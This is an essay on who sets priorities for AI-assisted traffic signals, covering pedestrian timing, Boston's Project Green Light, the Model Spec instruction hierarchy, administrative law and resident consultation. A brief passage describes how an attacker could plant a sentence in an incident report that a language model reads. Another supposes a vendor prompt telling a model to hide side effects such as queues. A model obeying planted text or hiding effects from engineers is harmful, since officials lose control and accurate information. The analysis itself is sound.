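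A pedestrian button lets the signal save time when nobody is crossing. Suppose a single car waits on a side street, next to the 45-foot crossing of the main road. The car needs 8 seconds of green and perhaps 5 of yellow and all-red. An automatic walk signal lengthens those 13 seconds to 20, and at 40 cycles an hour the main road loses almost five minutes of green. At 3 a.m., most of that time would be wasted.

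Where pedestrians must press a button to get a walk signal, those who don't press it, or press it a moment too late, may see the parallel traffic get a green light while their own signal stays at "don't walk". They then have to wait for the next cycle. Some people can't easily reach or find the button.

Boston uses automatic walk signals from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. downtown, in neighbourhood shopping districts and near places such as schools, stations and hospitals. It also uses them wherever people call for the signal in more than half of all cycles. Seattle's *Pedestrian Signal Timing Policy* (SDOT, 2021) likewise proposed extra criteria for where and when to use them. Under rules like these, a model can't skip the walk signal on a busy shopping street to save drivers a few seconds.

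Under the US manual, an agency may also let people who need more time to cross get it by holding the button for 2 seconds. Sensors may also follow a person across and extend the clearance time until the person reaches the other side.

### Signals that blind people can use

Blind people cannot use a walk signal that is only visual. Accessible signals add sounds, speech or a vibrating surface. Courts have ruled that two US cities could not treat these features as optional.

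In *American Council of the Blind of New York v. City of New York*, a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the city had violated disability law because more than 95 percent of its signalled junctions had no signals accessible to blind pedestrians. In 2021, the judge ordered the city to install them at more than 9,000 junctions over ten years and appointed a monitor to oversee the work. A federal court in Chicago ruled in 2023 that Chicago had also violated disability law, when fewer than 1 percent of its signalled junctions were accessible, and later set a timetable for installing more.

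The rulings concern access to information and do not set crossing times, but they matter for adaptive control. Many blind pedestrians decide when to cross by listening for parallel traffic to start moving. Caltrans warns that they lose this cue when the walk signal gives pedestrians a head start over cars. Traffic sounds also become a less reliable guide when a controller skips phases or changes their order. Changes that better protect sighted pedestrians could therefore put blind pedestrians at greater risk, unless the signal also makes a sound.

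These rights are also harder to trade away than a recommended walking speed. A city can consider cost when it plans accessible signals, but a drop in average delay doesn't excuse it from obeying a court order.

### Crossing times that follow the crowd

Engineers set the fixed minimums on the assumption that they cannot know who will turn up. Two Australian states are testing systems that lengthen the walk signal according to how many people are waiting.

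At Manly Wharf in Sydney, a ferry can turn a dozen waiting pedestrians into more than a thousand within minutes. Three thermal cameras watch the areas where people wait and estimate how full they are. The walk signal then lasts for one of four times, as de Kock, in *SCATS Research and Development*, explains:

| Share of the waiting area occupied | Walk signal |
|---|---|
| Up to 8% | 6 s |
| 8–15% | 9 s |
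| 15–27% | 12 s |
| Over 27% | 15 s |

The trial began in August 2024, and the new timing went live in June 2025. Afterwards, there were 34 percent fewer occasions when at least one person started crossing on the flashing red figure. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* presents this as a major safety gain. The result is encouraging, but it measures risky behaviour at one junction, and neither account reports a change in injuries or describes a comparison site. Some of the fall was almost automatic, since a longer walk signal lets more people start legally.

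The government also says the system reduces waiting by giving walk signals more often. But the published settings change only how long the walk signal lasts, and neither account includes waiting times.

The cameras detect crowds, not slow walkers, so an older person who arrives alone on a quiet morning gets the 6-second signal, the shortest of the four. A second trial, planned for 2026 near a high school in Parramatta, adds cameras that also detect vehicles and bicycles. Crowds are again the main concern there.

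South Australia announced a similar trial in July 2026. The state's walk signals typically last 5 seconds, and the new system will count the people waiting and lengthen the signal accordingly, according to the South Australian Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money* (2026). The trial is one of five sharing nearly half a million Australian dollars, and no results are available yet. Another of the five gives more green time to queues of vehicles. If both systems ran at the same junction, pedestrians and vehicles could need the same seconds, and someone would have to decide which group came first.

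Manly's design sets a fixed minimum time for pedestrians and can only extend it. If the cameras fail to detect someone, that person still gets 6 seconds and the normal clearance time. A system that could go below the minimum when it detected nobody would save more time, but a pedestrian it missed could be in danger.

### How much room the limits leave

Engineers object that every fixed limit leaves an adaptive system less time to adjust. Where two 45-foot streets meet, the pedestrian crossings alone take up 40 seconds of each cycle, so a controller running a 60-second cycle has 20 seconds left to shift between the streets. If the city planned for people who walk at 0.7 metres per second, the controller would have less than 7 seconds.

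A longer cycle could fix this, but everyone would wait longer. Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose the city also promises that nobody will wait more than 60 seconds for a 7-second walk signal. The cycle can then last at most 67 seconds. Two left-turn phases take 22 seconds, with 6 seconds of green and 5 of yellow and all-red in each. Adding the ordinary crossings brings the total to 62 seconds, which is within the limit. With the slower crossings, the total is 75 seconds, and no controller could meet every promise. The city would have to drop a turning phase, narrow the street or let people cross in two stages.

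The objection's arithmetic is therefore correct, but Boston's experience suggests that there is still useful room to adjust signal timing. Since 2024, the city has used Google's Project Green Light, which analyzes movement data from phones and suggests small timing changes to engineers. Boston has tried these suggestions at more than a quarter of about 900 signals, with the pedestrian standards in place. Franklin-Hodge reports that delay fell by an average of 13 percent at the modified junctions, although engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations. The reduction was in drivers' delay, and the article gives no equivalent figure for pedestrians.

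Writing for the Eno Center for Transportation, Franklin-Hodge also argues that a smarter system couldn't remove the conflict. A longer cycle near a busy train station might help traffic flow but delay pedestrians, who are the street's main users, and he calls this a choice about values. Once the city has fixed the crossing time, a better optimiser can find the plan that delays drivers least, but it can't determine whether 20 seconds is the right crossing time.

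Sensors offer a partial solution, because a limit that applies only when someone is present has no downside when the crossing is empty. This approach works only as well as the sensors detect people. In its comments on signal guidelines for Boston, WalkBoston proposed that the city not install "smart signals" unless they could detect and serve pedestrians.

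## Who has the authority to set the priorities

Limits such as Boston's crossing times leave part of each signal cycle free, and someone has to decide who gets that time. An engineer usually makes that decision for a conventional signal. When a language model takes plain-language instructions, other people can also affect the decision, including employees of companies that have no authority over the streets.

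### Whose words reach the lights

Suppose a city buys a signal-timing product that runs on one of OpenAI's models, and the city's engineers type their priorities into it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. The top two levels, root and system, belong to OpenAI alone. The developer, the company that builds a product on the model, ranks below them, followed by the user, who types into the finished product. Guidelines rank last, and even hints in the conversation can override them.

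OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

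| Author | What they write | Rank inside the model | Authority over the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Model Spec | Root and system | None |
| Vendor | The prompt built into the product | Developer | None beyond its contract |
| National standard-setters | Required and recommended timings | None of their own, though root rules tell the model not to break the law | Requirements bind the city |
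| Council or mayor | Plans, policies and budgets | None until someone enters them as instructions | Usually the highest local authority |
| Traffic engineer | Priority statements and settings | User | Delegated by the city or state |
| Police | Directions at the scene or, in Shanghai and Beijing, the priorities themselves | User, if an officer types them in | Drivers must follow an officer over the light |

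The last two columns are in nearly opposite orders. The model should put OpenAI's text first and the vendor's second, although neither company has public authority. A council vote, by contrast, has no effect on the model until somebody enters the decision.

OpenAI's top-level rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against breaking the law or causing direct physical harm. They might lead a model to refuse a request for dangerous signal timing, but they do not cover whether bus passengers should go before people on foot, so in practice the vendor's prompt has more influence over who waits.

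Outsiders can also interfere. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) describes a US study of a network of 100 signals in which researchers showed that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. An attacker targeting a language model might only need to slip a sentence into an incident report that the model reads.

### When two instructions conflict

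Suppose the vendor's built-in prompt instructs the model to minimise vehicle delay, and an engineer then types that people outside the railway station should wait no more than 40 seconds on average to cross. The model can do both when traffic is light. When the queue of cars grows and the two instructions conflict, the vendor's takes priority under OpenAI's ranking, because the vendor is the developer and the engineer is only a user. The engineer may never find out why, since users typically cannot see the developer's messages.

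The vendor could avoid this by instructing the model in the developer-level prompt to follow the city's priorities. The city could also write that prompt itself, if its contract allows.

When two instructions are at the same level, the model should follow the later one. If an engineer enters the council's priority on Monday and a night operator types the opposite at the same level on Friday, the operator's instruction applies. OpenAI's ranking has no level for a council, so to give the council precedence, the city would have to put its priority in the developer's prompt and leave operators at user level. Attaching the council's resolution as a document would not be enough, because under the 2025 text, quoted documents and data from other programs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

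OpenAI wants its model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A chatbot can do this by declining to answer, but a traffic signal that doesn't change keeps one street waiting. Engineers therefore need to choose a fallback plan in advance, and that plan has its own priorities.

Mowshowitz points out that the October 2026 revision also moved from root level to user level the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects. Users and developers can explicitly override a user-level principle. A long queue on the cross street is a side effect of favouring the main street, so a vendor could tell the model not to report it. The change may make little practical difference, but a city that wants those reports should ask for them explicitly.

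These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them, and other developers have their own rules. Even if a model obeyed perfectly, the rules would determine only which text it follows. The law determines which official prevails, and its order of precedence is different. A national requirement overrides a council resolution, but a national recommendation does not necessarily do so. Whether the council or the engineer prevails depends on the city's charter and state law, which may give a department control of signal timing and leave the council in control of the budget.

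### How Boston divides the decision

Boston uses an AI system, Google's Project Green Light, that has no connection to the signal controllers. It looks for changes that would reduce delay and idling, and suggests them to engineers. For example, it might suggest taking 5 seconds from one phase and giving them to another. If the engineers try a change, the system reports back within a few weeks and recommends keeping or undoing it, according to Franklin-Hodge's article for the Eno Center for Transportation.

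*Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, a City of Boston announcement apparently from 2025, reports a count of 114 junctions. Delay fell by an average of 13.5 percent in the programme's second phase, which the city evaluated with the traffic data company INRIX. Franklin-Hodge reported a similar 13 percent after leaving office, when the changes had reached more than a quarter of the city's signals.

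Franklin-Hodge does not make clear whether his average includes the locations, about a third of the total, where engineers reversed the changes because they did not help or did harm. If it excludes them, the suggestions achieved less on average than his figure.

Human review matters because Google's system infers the signal phases from vehicle movements and sometimes gets them wrong at complicated junctions. The system also doesn't account for effects on other people, so an engineer can refuse a longer cycle near a busy station because pedestrians would wait longer. The Boston Transportation Department's *Go Boston 2030* (2017) gives the city's engineers a written basis for such a refusal by listing "pedestrian-first traffic signals" among the city's policies. But it also lists "smart signal corridors" and doesn't establish which policy takes priority when the two conflict.

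Google controls none of Boston's traffic signals, and city engineers can reject its tool's suggestions, but it still influences the city's priorities by choosing what the tool looks for. The tool searches for ways to cut vehicle delay, which would not lead it to suggest a longer walk signal. Engineers can therefore reject a plan that hurts pedestrians but will not receive one designed to help them. They have to find those plans themselves, perhaps through the traditional retimings that the city still carries out, 81 of them in the fiscal year of the announcement. The report that recommends keeping or undoing a change also seems to rest on the same vehicle data as the suggestion.

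Franklin-Hodge regards trade-offs between pedestrians and vehicles as policy choices, and he warns the heads of transport departments not to let smarter technology lead them to outsource those choices or give them up. He doesn't call for councils to decide, however. Neither his article nor the city's announcement mentions a council vote on what Green Light should optimise.

### The argument for elected approval

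The case for going further than Boston has four premises:

1. Signal timing distributes waiting and risk.
2. How to distribute them is a value choice.
3. Value choices about public streets belong to accountable bodies.
4. A priority statement makes such a choice.

It follows that an accountable body should approve the priority statement.

Boston's experience suggests that changing signal timing doesn't always help some people at the expense of others. Some of Green Light's suggestions led engineers to broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured plans, and repairing a detector makes no one worse off. If AI mostly removes waste, a council has few trade-offs to decide. But once engineers have removed the waste, a further gain for one street usually means a loss for another. The losses can be small for each person and large in total. Under Plan B at the invented junction, 200 pedestrians an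 hour each wait about 30 seconds longer, which adds more than an hour and a half of waiting every hour. Risk shifts too, because a longer cycle brings more turning cars across the path of each group of pedestrians.

Engineers can reasonably answer the claim that distribution is a value choice by pointing out that councillors can't foresee what a choice will do. A plan that seems to favour a side street may back traffic up through the previous junction. Long waits may tempt people to cross on red. Priorities set by non-engineers could easily harm the people they were meant to help.

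This is a strong argument for listening to engineers, but their expertise lets them predict the results of each plan, not rank the plans. At the hypothetical junction, the better plan depends on whether a pedestrian counts for more than about 0.43 of a driver, and no traffic study can determine that. Mirjalili gives the example of a school junction at 8:30 a.m., where whoever sets the signal has to decide "whose time matters most" among queuing cars, a bus full of children, students on foot and a cyclist.

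Facts and values are hard to separate. A standard walking speed of 3.5 feet per second combines a measurement of how people walk with a decision about how many slower people won't have enough time to cross. A council that wrote its priority without engineers would probably miss decisions like this. It would do better to choose between several tested plans, with the engineers' forecast of who would wait under each.

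The premise about accountable bodies is the easiest to challenge, because councils may favour drivers, who vote and complain, over children and commuters from other towns, who can't vote in council elections. A council could follow every procedure, approve the priority "keep traffic moving" and leave pedestrians waiting two minutes to cross. An appointed engineer with a pedestrian policy might treat pedestrians better.

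Election campaigns can also distort transport decisions. During her re-election campaign, Boston's mayor, Michelle Wu, asked for a 30-day internal review of the city's transport projects. The review was supposed to improve public trust, but internal emails showed that it failed badly, according to the news site Streetsblog Mass' page of reports on Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the former streets chief.

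Defenders of council approval can answer that a council's bias is at least visible, because councillors vote under their own names and residents who dislike the result know whom to lobby. A vendor's prompt can be just as biased, and residents may not know it exists. Hard limits on crossing times would also apply whatever the council preferred. These points answer part of the objection, but residents without a vote still can't remove a councillor, so council approval alone doesn't protect them.

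The word "accountable" in the premise is also broader than "elected". A streets chief whom the mayor can dismiss is accountable, and so, in a different way, are police who answer to a city government. The case for elected approval therefore depends on a further claim, that the people who wait should be able to remove whoever made them wait. They can remove an appointed official only indirectly. That may be good enough for one junction, but it is harder to accept for a standing rule across a city.

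The problem with the last premise is speed. Boston's traffic centre typically makes more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month, or over 30 a day, according to the City of Boston. If an operator typed a sentence for each one, no council could approve them all, and waiting for a vote could delay an ambulance. But most of these sentences would apply an existing priority for an hour rather than set a new one.

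Duration and reach are a workable way to separate operating decisions from policy. "Clear the queue from the stadium until 11 p.m." is an operating decision and could expire automatically. "Prioritise the north-south direction", with no end date, is policy. Operators could still create a policy by accident if they favoured the same street every evening, so the council would need a regular report that added up their temporary instructions.

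This premise is also doubtful because the sentence may be too vague to determine any choice. The simulation by Zhao and colleagues showed that nobody can tell from the words alone how much traffic will get through on each street. A council that approved only the sentence would leave that distribution to the language model. The council would also need to approve the measured result, and review it when a new model changed it.

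### Is a priority statement a legal rule?

If a priority statement is legally a rule, the city may have to announce it before using it. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. A standing priority for a city's signals fits that description well because it covers everyone who arrives at a junction, applies from now on and puts a policy into effect. Under the Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, take written comments and explain its final decision. The national signal manual went through this process.

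But the Act binds only federal agencies. Cities follow state law and their own charters, and state versions of the Act mostly cover state agencies. American engineers routinely retime signals without public notice, and a city lawyer would probably conclude that a priority statement doesn't require notice either.

Even under the federal Act, it would be uncertain whether the priorities needed notice and comment, because general statements of policy do not. Courts ask, among other things, whether a statement binds the agency or leaves its staff free to depart from it. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court considered the contamination levels at which the Food and Drug Administration would act against food producers. The agency called these levels policy, but the court found that the agency treated them as binding and should have asked for comments first.

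By that reasoning, automation makes a priority statement look more like a rule. An engineer who reads "favour Main Street" can make an exception one day, but a controller trained on the sentence applies it in every cycle. The best counterargument is that the statement creates no new legal duty, because drivers already have to stop at red and the priority only changes how long the red lasts.

The US Constitution doesn't fill the gap. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings when the state raised all their valuations by 40 percent. The court reasoned that when a decision affects so many people, they are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". That reasoning supports having elected officials approve the priorities, because voters have some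 power over a council, a little over its engineers, and almost none over a vendor that writes a prompt.

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how software can weaken both kinds of protection, the individual hearing and the public rulemaking. Citron argues that programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the change. The change need not be deliberate. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers embedded wrong rules in public benefits systems "more often by mistake or inattention", and people lost benefits without explanation.

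Citron's concern about hearings applies poorly to traffic signals, because a benefits office makes a decision about a named person, who can ask for the file, while a red light applies to everyone who arrives. Her concern about rulemaking applies much better. Any resident can read a priority statement, unlike the code she criticises. But the statement doesn't show the trade-off that a trained controller has learned, which is the part Citron worries about, so a useful notice would also need to give the expected wait for each group.

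English law comes closer to requiring notice. A council doesn't need a formal traffic order to retime a signal. It must give public notice before it adds, alters or removes a pedestrian crossing, but councils don't normally treat a change of timing as an alteration. A separate rule may apply when a council sets a broader priority. Under regulations from 2012, councils run by a leader and cabinet or an elected mayor must give at least 28 clear days' notice of a "key decision". That includes a decision likely to have significant effects on communities in two or more wards, the districts that elect councillors.

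A standing priority for every signal in a town could well count as significant, while a new plan for one junction would not. The council makes the first judgement about what is significant. The notice informs residents of a coming decision but gives them no right to comment on it.

Parliament has also written something close to a priority statement. The Traffic Management Act 2004 requires local traffic authorities to aim at "securing the expeditious movement of traffic", as far as is reasonably practicable alongside their other policies. The Act defines traffic to include pedestrians, so an English council that told its interpreting model to "keep traffic moving" and counted only vehicles would be using a narrower definition than the Act's.

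## How residents have been consulted, and who was left out

When a council approves a priority statement, voters have a say. But many of the people waiting at a city's signals on a weekday can't vote there because they are too young, aren't citizens or live in another town. A city that wants to hear from them has to decide whom to ask, and ask in a way that can still change the priorities.

### Three tests of who should have a say

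An affected person is anyone whose waiting time, risk or ability to make a trip would change noticeably if the priority changed. That includes someone who avoids a frightening crossing but would use it if the timing were better. Being affected is one test of who should have a say, and the usual alternatives are living in the city and having a vote there.

| Group | Lives in the city? | Has a vote there? | Affected by the signals? |
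|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Yes | No | Yes, especially on the way to school |
| Non-citizens | Yes | Rarely in the United States; in the Netherlands, after five years at most | Yes |
| Disabled people | Yes | Usually | Often more than other people |
| Night workers | Often | Often | Yes, at hours that traffic studies tend to skip |
| Commuters from other towns | No | No | Yes, perhaps ten times a week |

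A rule that gives every resident a say is easy to check, and it includes children and non-citizens. But it leaves out a nurse who drives in from the next town every day, while including residents who never pass the junction. Giving a say only to people who can vote leaves out more people than the residence rule does, though voters have the power to remove a councillor.

Consulting the people a decision affects fits the problem best, but it is the hardest test to apply. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the test is circular, because who is affected depends on what gets decided. For example, if a city favours north-south traffic, drivers on the cross street may avoid the queue by cutting through a residential road. The people who live on that road would have had no reason to take part before the decision was made.

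A city can use different tests to decide who is counted, who is consulted and who votes. The commuting nurse has a strong claim to have her waiting time counted and to be asked about it, but a weaker claim to vote on the city's budget. Voters can authorise a priority while a wider group of affected people helps shape it.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee influence. Most disabled adults pass all three, but 20 wheelchair users among 1,000 voters will be outvoted whenever the others want something else. A night worker with full voting rights may be asleep during the daytime consultation and at work during the evening one. Parents can speak for their children, but a father who drives to work and a daughter who walks to school may want different things from the same signal.

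### Boston's school timetable

In 2017, Boston's school district used an algorithm to propose new school start times. The old timetable dated from 1990, when the district sorted schools into three groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 a.m. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years but never did. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, despite medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers' sleep and health. Younger children tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods.

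Each bus serves several schools in a morning, so changing one school's start time can mean buying more buses for another. To deal with this, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used an algorithm that scored possible timetables by a weighted average of several goals and searched for the best score (*From School Buses to Start Times*, 2019).

Choosing the goals was harder than it sounds. When the district surveyed people about their preferred times, they disagreed even within single schools, and the designers calculated that a small rise in overall satisfaction could require dozens of extra buses. People agreed more readily about broad aims. A consultation that began in 2016 produced four, with fairness as a condition on all of them:

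- Have as many high school students as possible start after 8:00 a.m.
- Have as few elementary pupils as possible finish after 4:00 p.m.
- Give priority to schools where many pupils have special needs.
- Spend the money saved on buses in classrooms.

The consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 public meetings, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The designers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between the goals, and the district picked one. In December 2017, the School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should follow the goals, and the district published the new times.

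The new timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would also return up to $18 million to classrooms. Under the old timetable, 39 percent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, the time most families wanted, a higher share than in any other large racial group. The new timetable would have raised the share to about 54 percent in every large group.

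The plan would have changed start times at 84 percent of Boston schools, some by two hours or more. Parents of young children found that a 9:30 start would become 7:15, and families with children at different schools faced three bus schedules each morning. An online petition gathered more than 8,000 signatures, about 80 people testified against the plan, and five city councillors asked for a delay. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, collected commentary describing parents who felt blindsided by a process that relied too heavily on a computer.

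The designers noticed that most critics at the decisive meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, where families may have been defending good start times. A civil rights lawyers' group and the local branch of the NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange work and childcare. A parent on a fixed early shift may lose more from a timetable that is better on average than an office worker who can come in late.

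The district never introduced the new times. Bertsimas and colleagues call this a delay to adjust the weights and constraints, whereas Goodman says the city abandoned the project. An official told K-12 Dive that parents needed more "community engagement" to understand the trade-offs. The district kept the new bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road and saved up to $5 million a year. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, an operations research association, adds that the policy of measurable goals had at least won approval.

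Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. Perhaps many would have, but the civil rights groups objected to the burden the change would place on poorer families, which a clearer account of the goals would not have reduced.

Goodman's criticism in The Regulatory Review is more convincing. The district consulted people about aims without showing them how their mornings would change or letting them try the model. None of the four goals was to limit how much a family's schedule would change. She argues that people might have put stability first if they had worked with a draft timetable, and she accepts that this would have meant less equity. QUEST's *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* likewise asks why algorithms were blamed for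 political decisions.

Families at schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates to the survey on start times. Those pupils were the most likely to have very early starts, and they kept the old times after the withdrawal.

A traffic department could easily repeat this. Nearly everyone would endorse "keep average waiting low", but few would guess that it might raise the wait on their own side street from 14 seconds to 41, as it does under Plan B at the invented junction. People need to see both the stated priority and the waiting times it would produce while the city can still change either.

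### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted a small group of affected people early and in detail about a system it had taken care to make fair. They told it to stop, but the city carried on for another 20 months.

The system, Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits to decide which ones investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag harms the applicant. Amsterdam began designing the system in 2019, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and, after consultation, age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by three news organisations.

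The city also had to define "fair." Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of an early test by four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
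| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. When the groups differ in how many applications need investigating, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures at once. The city chose the second, which spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It then changed how much each past case counted in training. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities but made the model less fair to parents.

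In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the council advised the city to end the experiment. It wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, the council also objected to discriminatory variables and the lack of democratic control.

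The developers removed some of the variables and continued. They believed they had listened, and the project manager doubted that the council would ever have approved the system, given its members' past experience of the benefits system. But the council had given its view on whether to build the system, and the city treated that as advice on how to build it. Elected councillors had even less say, and learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

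During the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more and was hardly better at picking out the right ones. The bias also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for consultants.

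openresearch.amsterdam gives a kinder account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, wrongful flags fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports worked from the pilot's outcome figures, broken down by group, so its version deserves more weight. The city supplied those figures, however, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

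Stopping also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. One of the developers called that "a bit like no decision". The complaint is fair, though the Participation Council had said for years that the existing process discriminated, and had not asked the city to leave it unchanged.

The objection to profiling hardly applies to traffic signals, but the timing of consultation still matters. If a city asks disabled residents to comment on an AI signal system after signing the contract, they can improve the settings but can't refuse the system. Amsterdam had discontinued the Participation Council by 2024.

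### Why complaints cannot stand in for residents

Consultation is slow, and a city already has thousands of complaints on file, but those complaints don't reliably show what residents need. A low count may mean that a neighbourhood has few problems, or that it has many that people don't report.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these apart by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree proves that the tree is there. The speed at which further reports of the same tree arrive, before an inspector comes, shows how readily people in that place report things:

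reporting rate = number of repeat reports / total time observed after the first report

Repeat reports can be used to estimate how long a fallen tree goes unreported, without knowing how many trees fell in total. Suppose ten fallen trees in one neighbourhood each lie for five days after the first report and attract 25 repeat reports between them. That is 25 reports over a combined 50 days, or one every two days, so a new fallen tree there should go unreported for about two days. If ten similar trees elsewhere attract only 10 repeats over the same period, the expected delay is five days.

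Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version, which adjusts for the type and severity of the problem, to over 100,000 reports about New York's street trees and over 900,000 reports to two Chicago departments. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. A typical hazardous tree was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a root damaging a pavement or sewer, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Inspections and repairs were also slower in Queens, so the city dealt with the most dangerous cases within about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens.

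In New York, neighbourhoods with more income, more graduates and more white residents reported problems faster. Some of these patterns differed in Chicago, so one city can't simply use another's correction for uneven reporting. Reporting rates in New York also rose with voter turnout. This is the most awkward finding for a council because it suggests that complaints tend to come from places that already have more influence through elections.

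Duplicate reports could help a traffic department with broken push-buttons, which many people encounter separately. They would help much less with long waits, since people rarely report a signal that is working as designed. Even a perfect correction for under-reporting would show only how often people would have complained, not whether someone who never complains would prefer a shorter wait or more time to cross.

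### Randomly selected assemblies

An assembly avoids self-selection by inviting people at random. Organisers send letters, then choose among those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, income and similar traits. Members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations.

Greater Cambridge, in England, held a citizens' assembly on transport in 2019. Over two weekends, 53 people considered how to reduce congestion, improve air quality and provide better public transport. The organisers recruited from the wider travel-to-work area as well as the city, so the assembly included commuters who could not vote in city elections. One of the aims members prioritised was to be "people centred", putting pedestrians and cyclists first, which is close to a priority statement. They most strongly supported closing roads to cars, followed by forms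 of road charging.

In 2023, the local partnership dropped its plan for a weekday congestion charge after widespread opposition. The assembly's 53 members had spent days weighing the evidence, but most people who would have paid the charge had not, and no assembly of that size can consent for everyone else. A representative assembly also includes few people from small groups. If one person in 50 uses a wheelchair, an assembly of 53 will have one wheelchair user or none. A city that wants disabled people's knowledge has to recruit more of them than their share of the population would suggest.

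In 2025, a French convention on children's timetables, made up of about 130 randomly selected citizens, recommended that secondary pupils start lessons at 9 a.m. Like the Boston plan, the recommendation leaves others to negotiate how to handle the disruption.

### Models that vote for their makers

An assembly can write a priority, but it can't oversee every junction. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this in *WeBuildAI* by giving each participant a small computer model that votes on their behalf. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff had to balance short drives for volunteers against the needs of poorer neighbourhoods, much as signal timing balances total delay against the longest individual waits.

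Participants each built one model by comparing pairs of possible recipients, from which software learned what mattered to them, and another by writing explicit scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules. The two methods could produce different priorities for the same person. One employee's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her choices between realistic cases favoured short journeys. A city could get similarly conflicting answers by asking residents about fairness in one survey and about a particular queue in another.

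For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. At a traffic signal, for example, five residents' models might choose between a long cycle, a short cycle and a medium cycle with extra crossing time. If three models rank them long, medium, short and two rank them medium, short, long, the long cycle gets 6 points, the short cycle 2 and the medium cycle 7. The medium cycle wins even though most models put the long one first.

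Without the short cycle, which nobody ranked first, the long cycle beats the medium one by three points to two. Whoever draws up the list of plans can therefore change the winner without changing any votes. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), a paper on participatory algorithm design, states the wider objection in its title.

The final system combined 23 models. Participants chose to weight the groups unequally, on average giving the charity's staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Lee and colleagues then reran 1,760 past donations through the system. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality shown here on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 68 under the staff's real decisions to 42. The typical journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and more food went to poorer areas. These results come from old data rather than live use, but they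 show that the staff's decisions had been neither fair nor especially efficient.

The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity lacked contact details for these clients, and that the clients knew little about how deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients later, and acknowledged that many people lack the time or the means to take part. The equivalent for a traffic system would be letting bus companies vote on behalf of their passengers.

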